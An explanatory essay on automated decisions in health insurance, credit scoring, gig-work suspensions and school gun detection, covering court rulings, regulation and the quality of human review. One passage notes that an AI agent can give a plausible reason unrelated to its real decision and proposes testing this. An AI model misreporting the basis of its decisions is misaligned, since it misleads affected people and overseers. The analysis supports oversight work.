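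A random sample of denials avoids the bias of looking only at those that patients appealed. A 2022 review by the US health department's inspector general found that 13% of sampled Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, about 71% of wrongly denied patients would have had to appeal to produce that year's reversals. That seems too high, so either insurers now make more mistakes or many of the reversed denials had been correct based on the original paperwork.

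The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. The denial rate doesn't show that first decisions have improved since 2024, because the earlier figures covered more insurers and included urgent requests. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces. Unlike Medicare Advantage, neither has automatic independent review, which may explain part of the difference.

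HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined 19 insurers' June 2024 decisions on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It found that insurers denied 12% of requests, patients appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For denials issued by naviHealth, which handled half of all requests, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%.

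These figures are not evidence about nH Predict, because they concern admission to a facility. The Lokken plaintiffs complain mainly about the end of a stay, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in May 2023. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives even higher denial rates for naviHealth in two other settings, 73% for long-term hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals. UnitedHealth's evidence, which the court accepted, is that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in either setting, so those denials were apparently made without it.

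An insurer can also save money, even if nobody intends it, by denying valid requests and paying only when patients appeal. KFF cites an average Medicare payment of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 such stays and reverses the 18 denials that patients appeal, it still avoids paying about $1.3 million for the other 82, minus the cost of any other care those patients receive.

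### Appeals that succeed too late

A patient in a skilled nursing facility normally gets at least two days' notice that her coverage will end, and can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision. Suppose she is 80, has broken her hip, and would owe the facility $400 a day if she stayed and lost. She might go home while she waits because she can't risk the money. If she wins two weeks later, the insurer can pay for a new stay, but she will have missed two weeks of therapy, and someone else may have her bed. Winning also won't undo an injury if she fell on the stairs in the meantime.

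The obvious holding action is for the insurer to keep paying until the reviewer answers, as *Goldberg* required for welfare. Five more days would cost $2,000 (*L*). Suppose one in ten patients sent home too early suffers a setback that costs $50,000, so the average harm (*H*) is $5,000. The threshold is then 71.4%, as it was for the bank. In the example of the five similar patients, only three (60%) are ready to leave by the predicted day, so the prediction would be too weak to justify ending coverage, even though it is exactly right on average.

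Patients whose insurer refuses to approve their admission to a facility can also lose time they can't get back. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days. Many of these patients wait in hospital, where their plan may charge them for each extra day.

Lawsuits take far longer than appeals of denied claims. By September 2026, five of the eight named plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case had died and were represented by their estates. UnitedHealth's February court filing still listed two of them, Carol Clemens and William Hull, as individuals. These deaths do not show that the denials harmed the patients, but any compensation will now go to their heirs.

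A PxDx denial usually concerns a bill for treatment the patient has already had, so it is easier to reverse. An insurer that pays a wrongly refused bill a year late can still repair most of the harm, unless the refusal has put the patient in debt or led them to avoid further treatment. But many people will pay a small bill without questioning it, and then nobody corrects the mistake.

### Laws that require a clinician

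Federal rules already require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. Since the 2024 plan year, these insurers have also had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, so they cannot use a private formula to make coverage stricter. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but that they must look at the patient's current condition and cannot end the stay based on the prediction alone.

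California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. An insurer's tool also may not base its output solely on group data, which would rule out deciding one patient's case from an average length of stay alone.

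Other states have since chosen different wording:

- Nebraska does not let an AI algorithm be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Texas does not let an automated system make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", though insurers may use one for administrative work.

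An insurer could comply with a ban on denying claims solely on software output by having a doctor sign each denial, as long as the doctor can point to some other reason. Arizona's rule requires more of the reviewer, but to enforce it, a regulator would have to find out how the doctor reached each decision. The Texas rule is the strictest, but it is hard to tell when a tool has partly made a decision. For example, an estimate that only sets a review date might count as administrative, even if an earlier review leads to an earlier denial.

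These state laws probably would not have protected Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Many large employers pay for their workers' care themselves, and federal law also largely exempts their plans from state insurance rules.

### Whether a doctor's signature is a check

A doctor's signature is independent verification only if the doctor has time to examine the case, sees evidence the software did not use, and can disagree without being penalised.

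The allegations about Cigna describe a failure on the first two counts. Nobody can read a medical file in one second. At that speed, a doctor could sign 100,000 denials in 28 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight doctors. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, which is little compared with a $2,000 scan but more than a $20 blood test. When a claim is worth less than the review, the insurer can pay it, because denying it unread leaves the patient with the whole cost of any mistake.

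The doctor also needs more than the two codes that PxDx compared. If the clinic typed the wrong diagnosis, the doctor would have to read the clinical notes to find the mistake.

On paper, naviHealth's process is much better. Its coordinators can approve care but not deny it, so a denial needs a second person. UnitedHealth says its medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks and review each patient's clinical information. It does not say how long they spend on a case, or whether they know the predicted discharge date when they decide. Knowing the date may unintentionally influence their decisions. naviHealth could test this by hiding the date from some of its doctors and comparing their decisions with the others'.

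The most important open question in the Lokken case is whether naviHealth's staff were free to disagree with the algorithm. Coordinators who can approve a longer stay but risk discipline for missing the 1% target have a reason not to approve it. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how both coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, which should show whether the target also applied to the doctors. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that they paid premiums for a review process they did not receive, a theory of damages that does not require them to prove each denial wrong.

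Human reviewers can also apply crude rules. HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some of that gap may be justified, because a nursing home already provides some care. But reviewers may also be assuming that residents can just return to their rooms after an operation, even when they need daily therapy. A law that requires a clinician to decide would not correct that assumption.

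### WISeR and payment by savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval in advance. On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing wider use of advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some procedures for orthopaedic pain.

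Technology companies review the requests, using AI among other tools. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or provide the treatment and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. CMS excluded emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay, so a mistaken refusal does less harm than in the nursing cases.

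The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10% and a nerve stimulator cost $20,000, a company would earn $2,000 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. The company also chooses the clinician who signs the refusal and decides how much time each case gets. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, and the right to resubmit means that a careless refusal may create more work for the company. These protections are weakest when a doctor gives up after the first refusal, because the company then keeps its share whether or not the patient needed the implant.

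CMS has reason to expect savings. KFF reports that an earlier programme requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and CMS extended it nationwide. In 2022, traditional Medicare reversed only 28.7% of the refusals that went to a first appeal, far below the rate in Medicare Advantage, though patients and providers appealed just 6.4% of refusals. CMS can't judge whether WISeR works from savings alone, because Medicare saves as much when a company refuses a needed implant as when it refuses an unnecessary one. To tell these refusals apart, CMS could have outside doctors review a random sample, including refusals nobody appealed. About 400 cases would be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points.

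## When European law treats a score as the decision

American health insurers say clinicians, not software, deny claims. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument when a woman who could not get a loan asked how it had calculated her score. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a score can be a decision if a lender relies on it strongly enough.

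### The loan applicant and the three conditions

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. Hesse's data protection regulator rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

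Her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Suppose this meant a 14% chance that she would default, and that a bank would earn €500 if she repaid and lose €6,000 if she didn't. Under the cost rule, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 7.7% (500/6,500). If a wrong entry had lowered her score by eight points, correcting it would cut her estimated chance of default to 6%, and she would get the loan. But she could not tell how much any entry affected her score without knowing how SCHUFA used it.

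Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's reliability or finances.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

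The CJEU reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

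SCHUFA clearly met the second condition, since its software calculated the score. On the first, the judges noted that the GDPR does not define "decision", but that its preamble says the word may include "a measure". They thought this broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. On the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. They concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produces it is already making an automated decision.

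### The gap the Court wanted to close

The judges worried about what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ could not have demanded this from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank that buys a score generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

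By the same reasoning, the US Justice Department's argument that SAVE disqualifies nobody would fail wherever officials cancelled the registrations of almost everyone SAVE flagged.

Credit scores remained legal after the ruling, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court considered only a German law on scoring, and had serious doubts about it because the law regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but said any such law must require sound statistical methods and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination.

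### Objections to the ruling

The same score can be a decision at one bank and not at another. If one bank automatically rejects everyone who scores below 90% and another also weighs income and savings, SCHUFA could fall under Article 22 only when it supplies scores to the first. Verfassungsblog points out that an agency must give people some of the required information before it processes their data, but may not know then how a bank, employer or insurer will use the score. The article suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses the score.

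Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, dispute the ruling's factual premise. In their experience as privacy lawyers, credit agencies' contracts usually tell lenders not to decide on the score alone. They also think the ruling doesn't affect all predictive AI, because it covers only outputs that carry great weight and have significant effects.

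Their narrower reading fits the judgment, but a contract is poor evidence of what a bank does. A bank can collect payslips from every applicant and still refuse everyone with a low score. The CJEU also gave no figure for how strong the reliance has to be. The refusal rate alone can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, but 900 of the 1,000 also fail an income test it would have applied anyway. Only the other 100 show how much the score mattered. The bank refused 70 of them, so its reliance on the score is closer to 70% than 97%.

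### What a person is entitled to know

A second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

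The Austrian court's expert thought CK needed far more: the data about her, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earned the same value. The expert also thought the company should supply a list of other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU required less disclosure than the expert had called for, but a better explanation than the company had given. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly and concisely enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

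For example, the company might tell her that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of four months. If she had actually lived there for six years, she would know what to correct. But if her age and sex had also counted against her, a company that mentioned only the address would have left out the factors she had most reason to challenge.

The explanation also has to be true. An AI agent can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision, so its operator should test the reason by running the case again with only the cited fact changed. If the agent refuses CK in nine runs out of ten when she has lived at her address for a short time, and in eight out of ten when she has lived there for a long time, the length of her stay explains little of the refusal.

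Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

CK's case also shows how slowly the right can work. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the decision then ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, even though the company had told her nothing more. More than five years after her win, she was still trying to get an explanation.

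### When human review is only symbolic

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so companies have good reason to say that someone did. Uber made this argument after it permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, explains that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

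In 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam found enough human intervention in Uber's decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

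The court therefore ruled on what Uber could prove, though Uber's staff may have read every file carefully. An interview isn't conclusive either, since one employee can listen to a driver and approve the flag regardless, while another might clear a driver from the trip records without phoning anyone. Guidelines that European regulators finalised in 2018 set a more direct test. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

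A company could support its case with records of what each reviewer looked at, how long they took and how often they rejected a flag. If one flag in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is about 0.5%. A reviewer who has approved 50 in a row has therefore almost certainly missed a mistake, unless the flags are much more accurate than that.

The appeal court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much each had counted. Uber had argued that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection, but the judges found that this did not justify withholding everything. Uber then failed to comply fully in the case of two drivers and was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to a statement by the drivers' union (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

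The Dutch court held that the right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only solely automated decisions. A company that adds a genuine human reviewer therefore gives people a better decision but may owe them less of an explanation. Metikoš argues that people also need an explanation when an employee decides but an algorithm plays a crucial part, and notes that Austria's regulator granted one in such a case in 2020.

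### Temporary suspensions

European regulators have since also applied Article 22 to temporary measures. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says Uber had suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud without any human intervention. The Dutch authority counted these suspensions as automated decisions because drivers cannot earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked.

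Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never closed accounts for fraud without human review, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and the other years in the case, which covered 2018 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal, and courts often reduce or overturn such fines.

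If the decision stands, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by calling an action temporary, but it could still choose a smaller temporary measure. Some of the suspended drivers had allegedly taken detours to raise the fare. Uber could have held back the disputed part of the fare, perhaps €12, and let the driver keep working while an employee checked the route. A wrongly flagged driver would then have waited a few days for €12 instead of losing several days' income.

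### A second AI agent as the reviewer

If Uber replaced its two reviewers with an AI agent that reads the trip records and confirms or rejects each fraud flag, the agent's review would almost certainly not count as human involvement. No person would have considered the driver's case, so the decision would rest solely on automated processing, however many programs took part. The 2018 guidelines predate such agents, but their test requires a person who can change the decision. An employee who wrote the agent's instructions months earlier would not meet that test either, because they would know nothing about this driver.

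The agent might still be the better reviewer. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, an agent that checks the flags against independent location data might catch 80 of the errors, while an employee who approves every flag catches none. In that case, the company should use the agent to remove bad flags and have a person examine the rest before closing any accounts. That person needs to see the trip records and the driver's reply, not just the agent's summary.

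A second agent could also change the legal position of the company that supplied the flag. If the agent adopts nearly every flag, the supplier's output determines the result, so under the CJEU's reasoning the supplier is making a decision too. If the agent often rejects flags because of other evidence, the supplier may fall outside Article 22, but the company running the agent is still covered. The supplier's duties could therefore depend on how often its customer's agent adopts its flags. The supplier may be unable to observe this, and the customer could change it with a software update.

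Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that the SCHUFA ruling applies to AI-based decisions more generally, though Boardman and Lölfing think this ignores cases in which the output is only one factor among several. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they use, so a bank could not blame its agent for an unlawful freeze.

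### When the supplier and the user are different companies

Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a *controller* and has to comply with Article 22, while one that only follows a controller's instructions is a *processor*. A credit agency that collects its own data and designs its own scores is a controller, so after the SCHUFA ruling both the agency and the lender can owe duties to the same applicant. A software firm that runs an agent on a bank's instructions is normally a processor, so the bank has to justify and explain the decision.

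A company that buys scores may also need information that only the supplier has. A bank's contract should therefore require the scoring agency to explain individual results and report changes to its model. Otherwise the bank may owe an applicant an explanation that it cannot give.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If SCHUFA erased a wrong entry, it would normally have to tell the bank. But Article 19 does not require the bank to reconsider the loan. An agent that only updates its records would leave the applicant without the loan, so its operator should also have it search for past decisions that relied on the old entry.

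The EU's AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its name on it, and the *deployer*, which uses it. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it sells a system under its own name, modifies it substantially, or puts it to a new high-risk use. A bank that bought a general-purpose agent to answer emails and then used it to assess loan applications could therefore become responsible for the agent's design.

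### Which rules apply in December 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate most significant decisions without needing one of the three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In other cases, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it.

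The British law counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging that involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling. That should make it harder to count an employee who just approves a score as meaningful involvement. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after the UK left the EU.

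Neither the British rules nor Article 22 clearly requires a company to wait for human review before it acts. A driver may get the right to speak to someone only after losing a week's income. If no exception applies, the EU's general ban can therefore protect people from irreversible actions better than a right to review afterwards.

The AI Act would require more preparation, but most of the relevant duties have not started. Articles 14 and 26 cover high-risk systems, which include those that judge creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or help to end someone's employment. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties.

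| Provision | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions without an exception | Applies in the EU |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Applies in the UK |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design systems that people can understand, override and stop | Starts December 2, 2027 |
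| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, and tell those affected that they use it | Starts December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | Appears to apply since August 2, 2026 |

The dates for Articles 14 and 26 apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, while systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies were meant to follow, and had published only one by that month.

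Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and to disregard that output when it is wrong. Articles 14 and 26 both call for oversight by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so a second AI agent could not fill the role.

Article 86 would help with the gap Metikoš described. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the provision covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person was involved. Someone like the fourth Uber driver could then ask what part the software played.

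It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86's right to an explanation yet. The amendment kept the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 for provisions without their own date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and Article 86 seems to be one of them. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the first of these, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A company could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right too if they had wanted to.

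Even when all of these provisions apply, they will not cover some harmful flags. The credit scoring entry in the Act's list excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and no other entry clearly covers a bank's monitoring of its customers' payments. A bank would therefore probably have no duties under Articles 14, 26 or 86 for software that freezes accounts. The customer would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, because the EU's anti-money-laundering rule on human intervention does not mention freezes.

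## A false gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, school and police staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an automated gun alert, saw no gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police officers still drove to Kenwood High School, pointed their guns at a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos, and handcuffed him. The kind of human review that European law relies on had correctly found that the alert was false, but the officers never received that finding.

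### Nineteen minutes

The alert came from Omnilert, a company whose software searches security-camera footage for objects that look like guns. When the software flags an object, Omnilert's own staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The school system's safety office then validates or cancels the alert, and calls the police only if it validates it. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The update gives this timeline:

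| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

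Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the lawsuit the four boys filed in November 2026. They allege that at least six police cars pulled up, and that officers made them all kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon. One officer allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

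The police soon removed the handcuffs, but they could not undo all the harm. Allen told a local television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die. A month later he was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner. If one of the boys had run or reached for his phone, the mistake could have been fatal.

### How the cancellation got lost

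Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, though it took only three to resolve it. Each extra recipient might act on an alert without knowing that someone has cancelled it. If each recipient had a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one would miss it would be about 26% with fifteen recipients and about 6% with three.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that principals "are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He may count toy guns as correct detections, since he also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with them. But if the security team misses a real gun, nobody at the school will have seen the picture. Baltimore County could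 avoid some of the confusion by notifying principals only after the safety office has validated an alert or failed to respond within a set time.

The cancellation also left the original message unchanged. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the system announced the cancellation in a second text. The principal opened the first text, followed its link to a video and paused to enlarge the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

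Omnilert could have made the link in the first text open a page marked "cancelled", but that would not have corrected any copies of the alert. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, which the officer forwarded to the police. A screenshot doesn't change when the alert is cancelled, so anyone who receives one needs a way to look up the original alert.

According to the inspector general's report, the principal tried to contact safety staff, though The Banner's account does not make clear whether this came before the call to the resource officer. A principal who sees what looks like a gun outside the school and can't reach the safety office has good reason to call the police. The procedure should have given her a quick way to learn that the safety office had already decided.

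### From a possible gun to a person with a weapon

At 7:04 the alert meant that Omnilert's software and staff had identified an object as a possible gun. By 7:23 an officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. That description left out the cancellation and the age of the image, which was already 13 minutes old when the principal reported it.

The police department said its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", in a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Even if that is true, better information would have called for a different response. Officers have a reason to draw their guns when they expect to meet an armed person, but not when they are asked to look into a cancelled camera alert.

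Some of the wording also made the alert seem more certain than it was. Omnilert's spokesperson said its staff had "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun being held. Someone later in the process could easily take "verified" to mean that staff had confirmed a gun, when they had confirmed only a resemblance.

A dispatcher may also mistake repetition for corroboration, because a report that has come through a camera, a principal and a police officer sounds stronger than one from a camera alone. If an alert has a 1% chance of being right, and each independent witness who confirms it multiplies the odds by ten, two witnesses would raise the chance to about 50%. But the principal and the resource officer relied on the same footage as the software, so their reports should have raised the chance very little.

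### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general reported in November 2025, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the main figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the county's schools over two years, fewer than 1% required police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, the schools would receive 400 alerts, of which fewer than four would require police.

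The lawsuit treats the other 99% as false positives. Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A realistic toy gun may justify talking to a student even if it doesn't justify calling the police. But for someone deciding whether to send armed officers, the relevant precision is still below 1%.

The software allegedly put the probability of a gun at 90%. Either this alert scored far higher than most alerts the schools received, or the scores greatly overstate the risk, as the bank detector's uncorrected score did. The school system could find out which is true by comparing the scores on its past alerts with what reviewers found.

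The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it analyzes objects, not race or gender. This reasoning is incomplete, since software that does not analyze race can still misidentify objects more often in dark-skinned hands. Comparing error rates would show whether it does. Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students, a question that testing the software could not answer.

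Investigators were told that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the school system provided no attendance logs to confirm it. The investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so everyone sees the same display, and training staff twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners that November, and told principals to take concerns directly to senior safety or school officials. The police said they would remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

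Training helps only if people remember it when they think they are looking at a gun. *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends changes that depend less on the principal's memory. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would know when a call had started with an AI alert. With those changes, the precinct could have stopped the response even if the principal and the resource officer had made the same mistakes.

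The students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training. No court has yet tested their allegations. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the school system is standing by the technology.

### What two minutes can cost

A school may not have time for the checks that a bank or a benefits agency can make. The 1988 computer matching law lets agencies act before a notice period ends when waiting could threaten public safety. In January 2025 a 17-year-old fatally shot 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Nashville's Antioch High School, which also had Omnilert's software. A student injured in the attack alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun. The shooting shows that people can die when a real gunman isn't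 stopped, but if the allegation is true, a faster response to alerts would not have helped in this case.

With *p* and *H* as in the cost rule, let *D* be the average harm from a two-minute delay when the gun is real. Ignoring the small cost of staff time, and assuming the check gives the right answer, checking first is better when

*pD* < (1 − *p*)*H*.

If *p* is 1%, the school should check first unless the delay would do more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful armed response. If *p* is 90%, it should act at once when the delay would do more than one-ninth as much harm as a wrongful response. A principal who believes the software's score could therefore reasonably do the opposite of what the alerts' record supports.

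These ratios still understate the case for speed, because *D* may be very large. Suppose one in 10,000 armed responses to a false alert kills someone. An immediate response would then save lives overall if a two-minute delay led to a death in more than about 1% of cases with a real gun. A police chief might well believe it does. But officers would also confront innocent people about 99 times for each real gun, and those confrontations are harmful even when nobody is injured.

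The police can often avoid this choice by driving to the school while someone checks the alert. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal reported it. If the police had set out at 7:04 and also taken six minutes, they would have arrived at 7:10, four minutes after the cancellation. The check would not have delayed them, provided that a dispatcher could turn the officers back.

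Doing this for every alert would waste a lot of police time. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Even 3,000 alerts over two years would mean about four police trips a day, nearly all unnecessary. Instead, police could set out early only when the safety office can't quickly rule out a gun, or when someone at the school reports seeing one.

Several checks fit within two minutes. Looking up an alert's status takes seconds, and a phone call to the safety office takes a minute if somebody answers. Watching the original video again is less useful because the principal had watched it and still reported the alert. A live camera can provide new evidence, but it might not have settled this case because Allen said he had put the empty bag in his pocket before the police came.

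By 7:17, there was very little reason left to skip checking the alert's status. Thirteen minutes had passed since the alert, so a ten-second check would have added almost nothing to the delay.

### Whether the technology worked as intended

Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program relies on human verification and had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to examine. Omnilert's spokesperson said the image looks like a gun to most people even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who saw the image that evening, said it looked like a bag of chips.

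Police body-camera footage shows several officers concluding that the image looked more like a bag, but they had already searched Allen and knew he had no gun. The reviewers' cancellation of the alert is better evidence that people could recognise the mistake, because it came before anyone had searched him.

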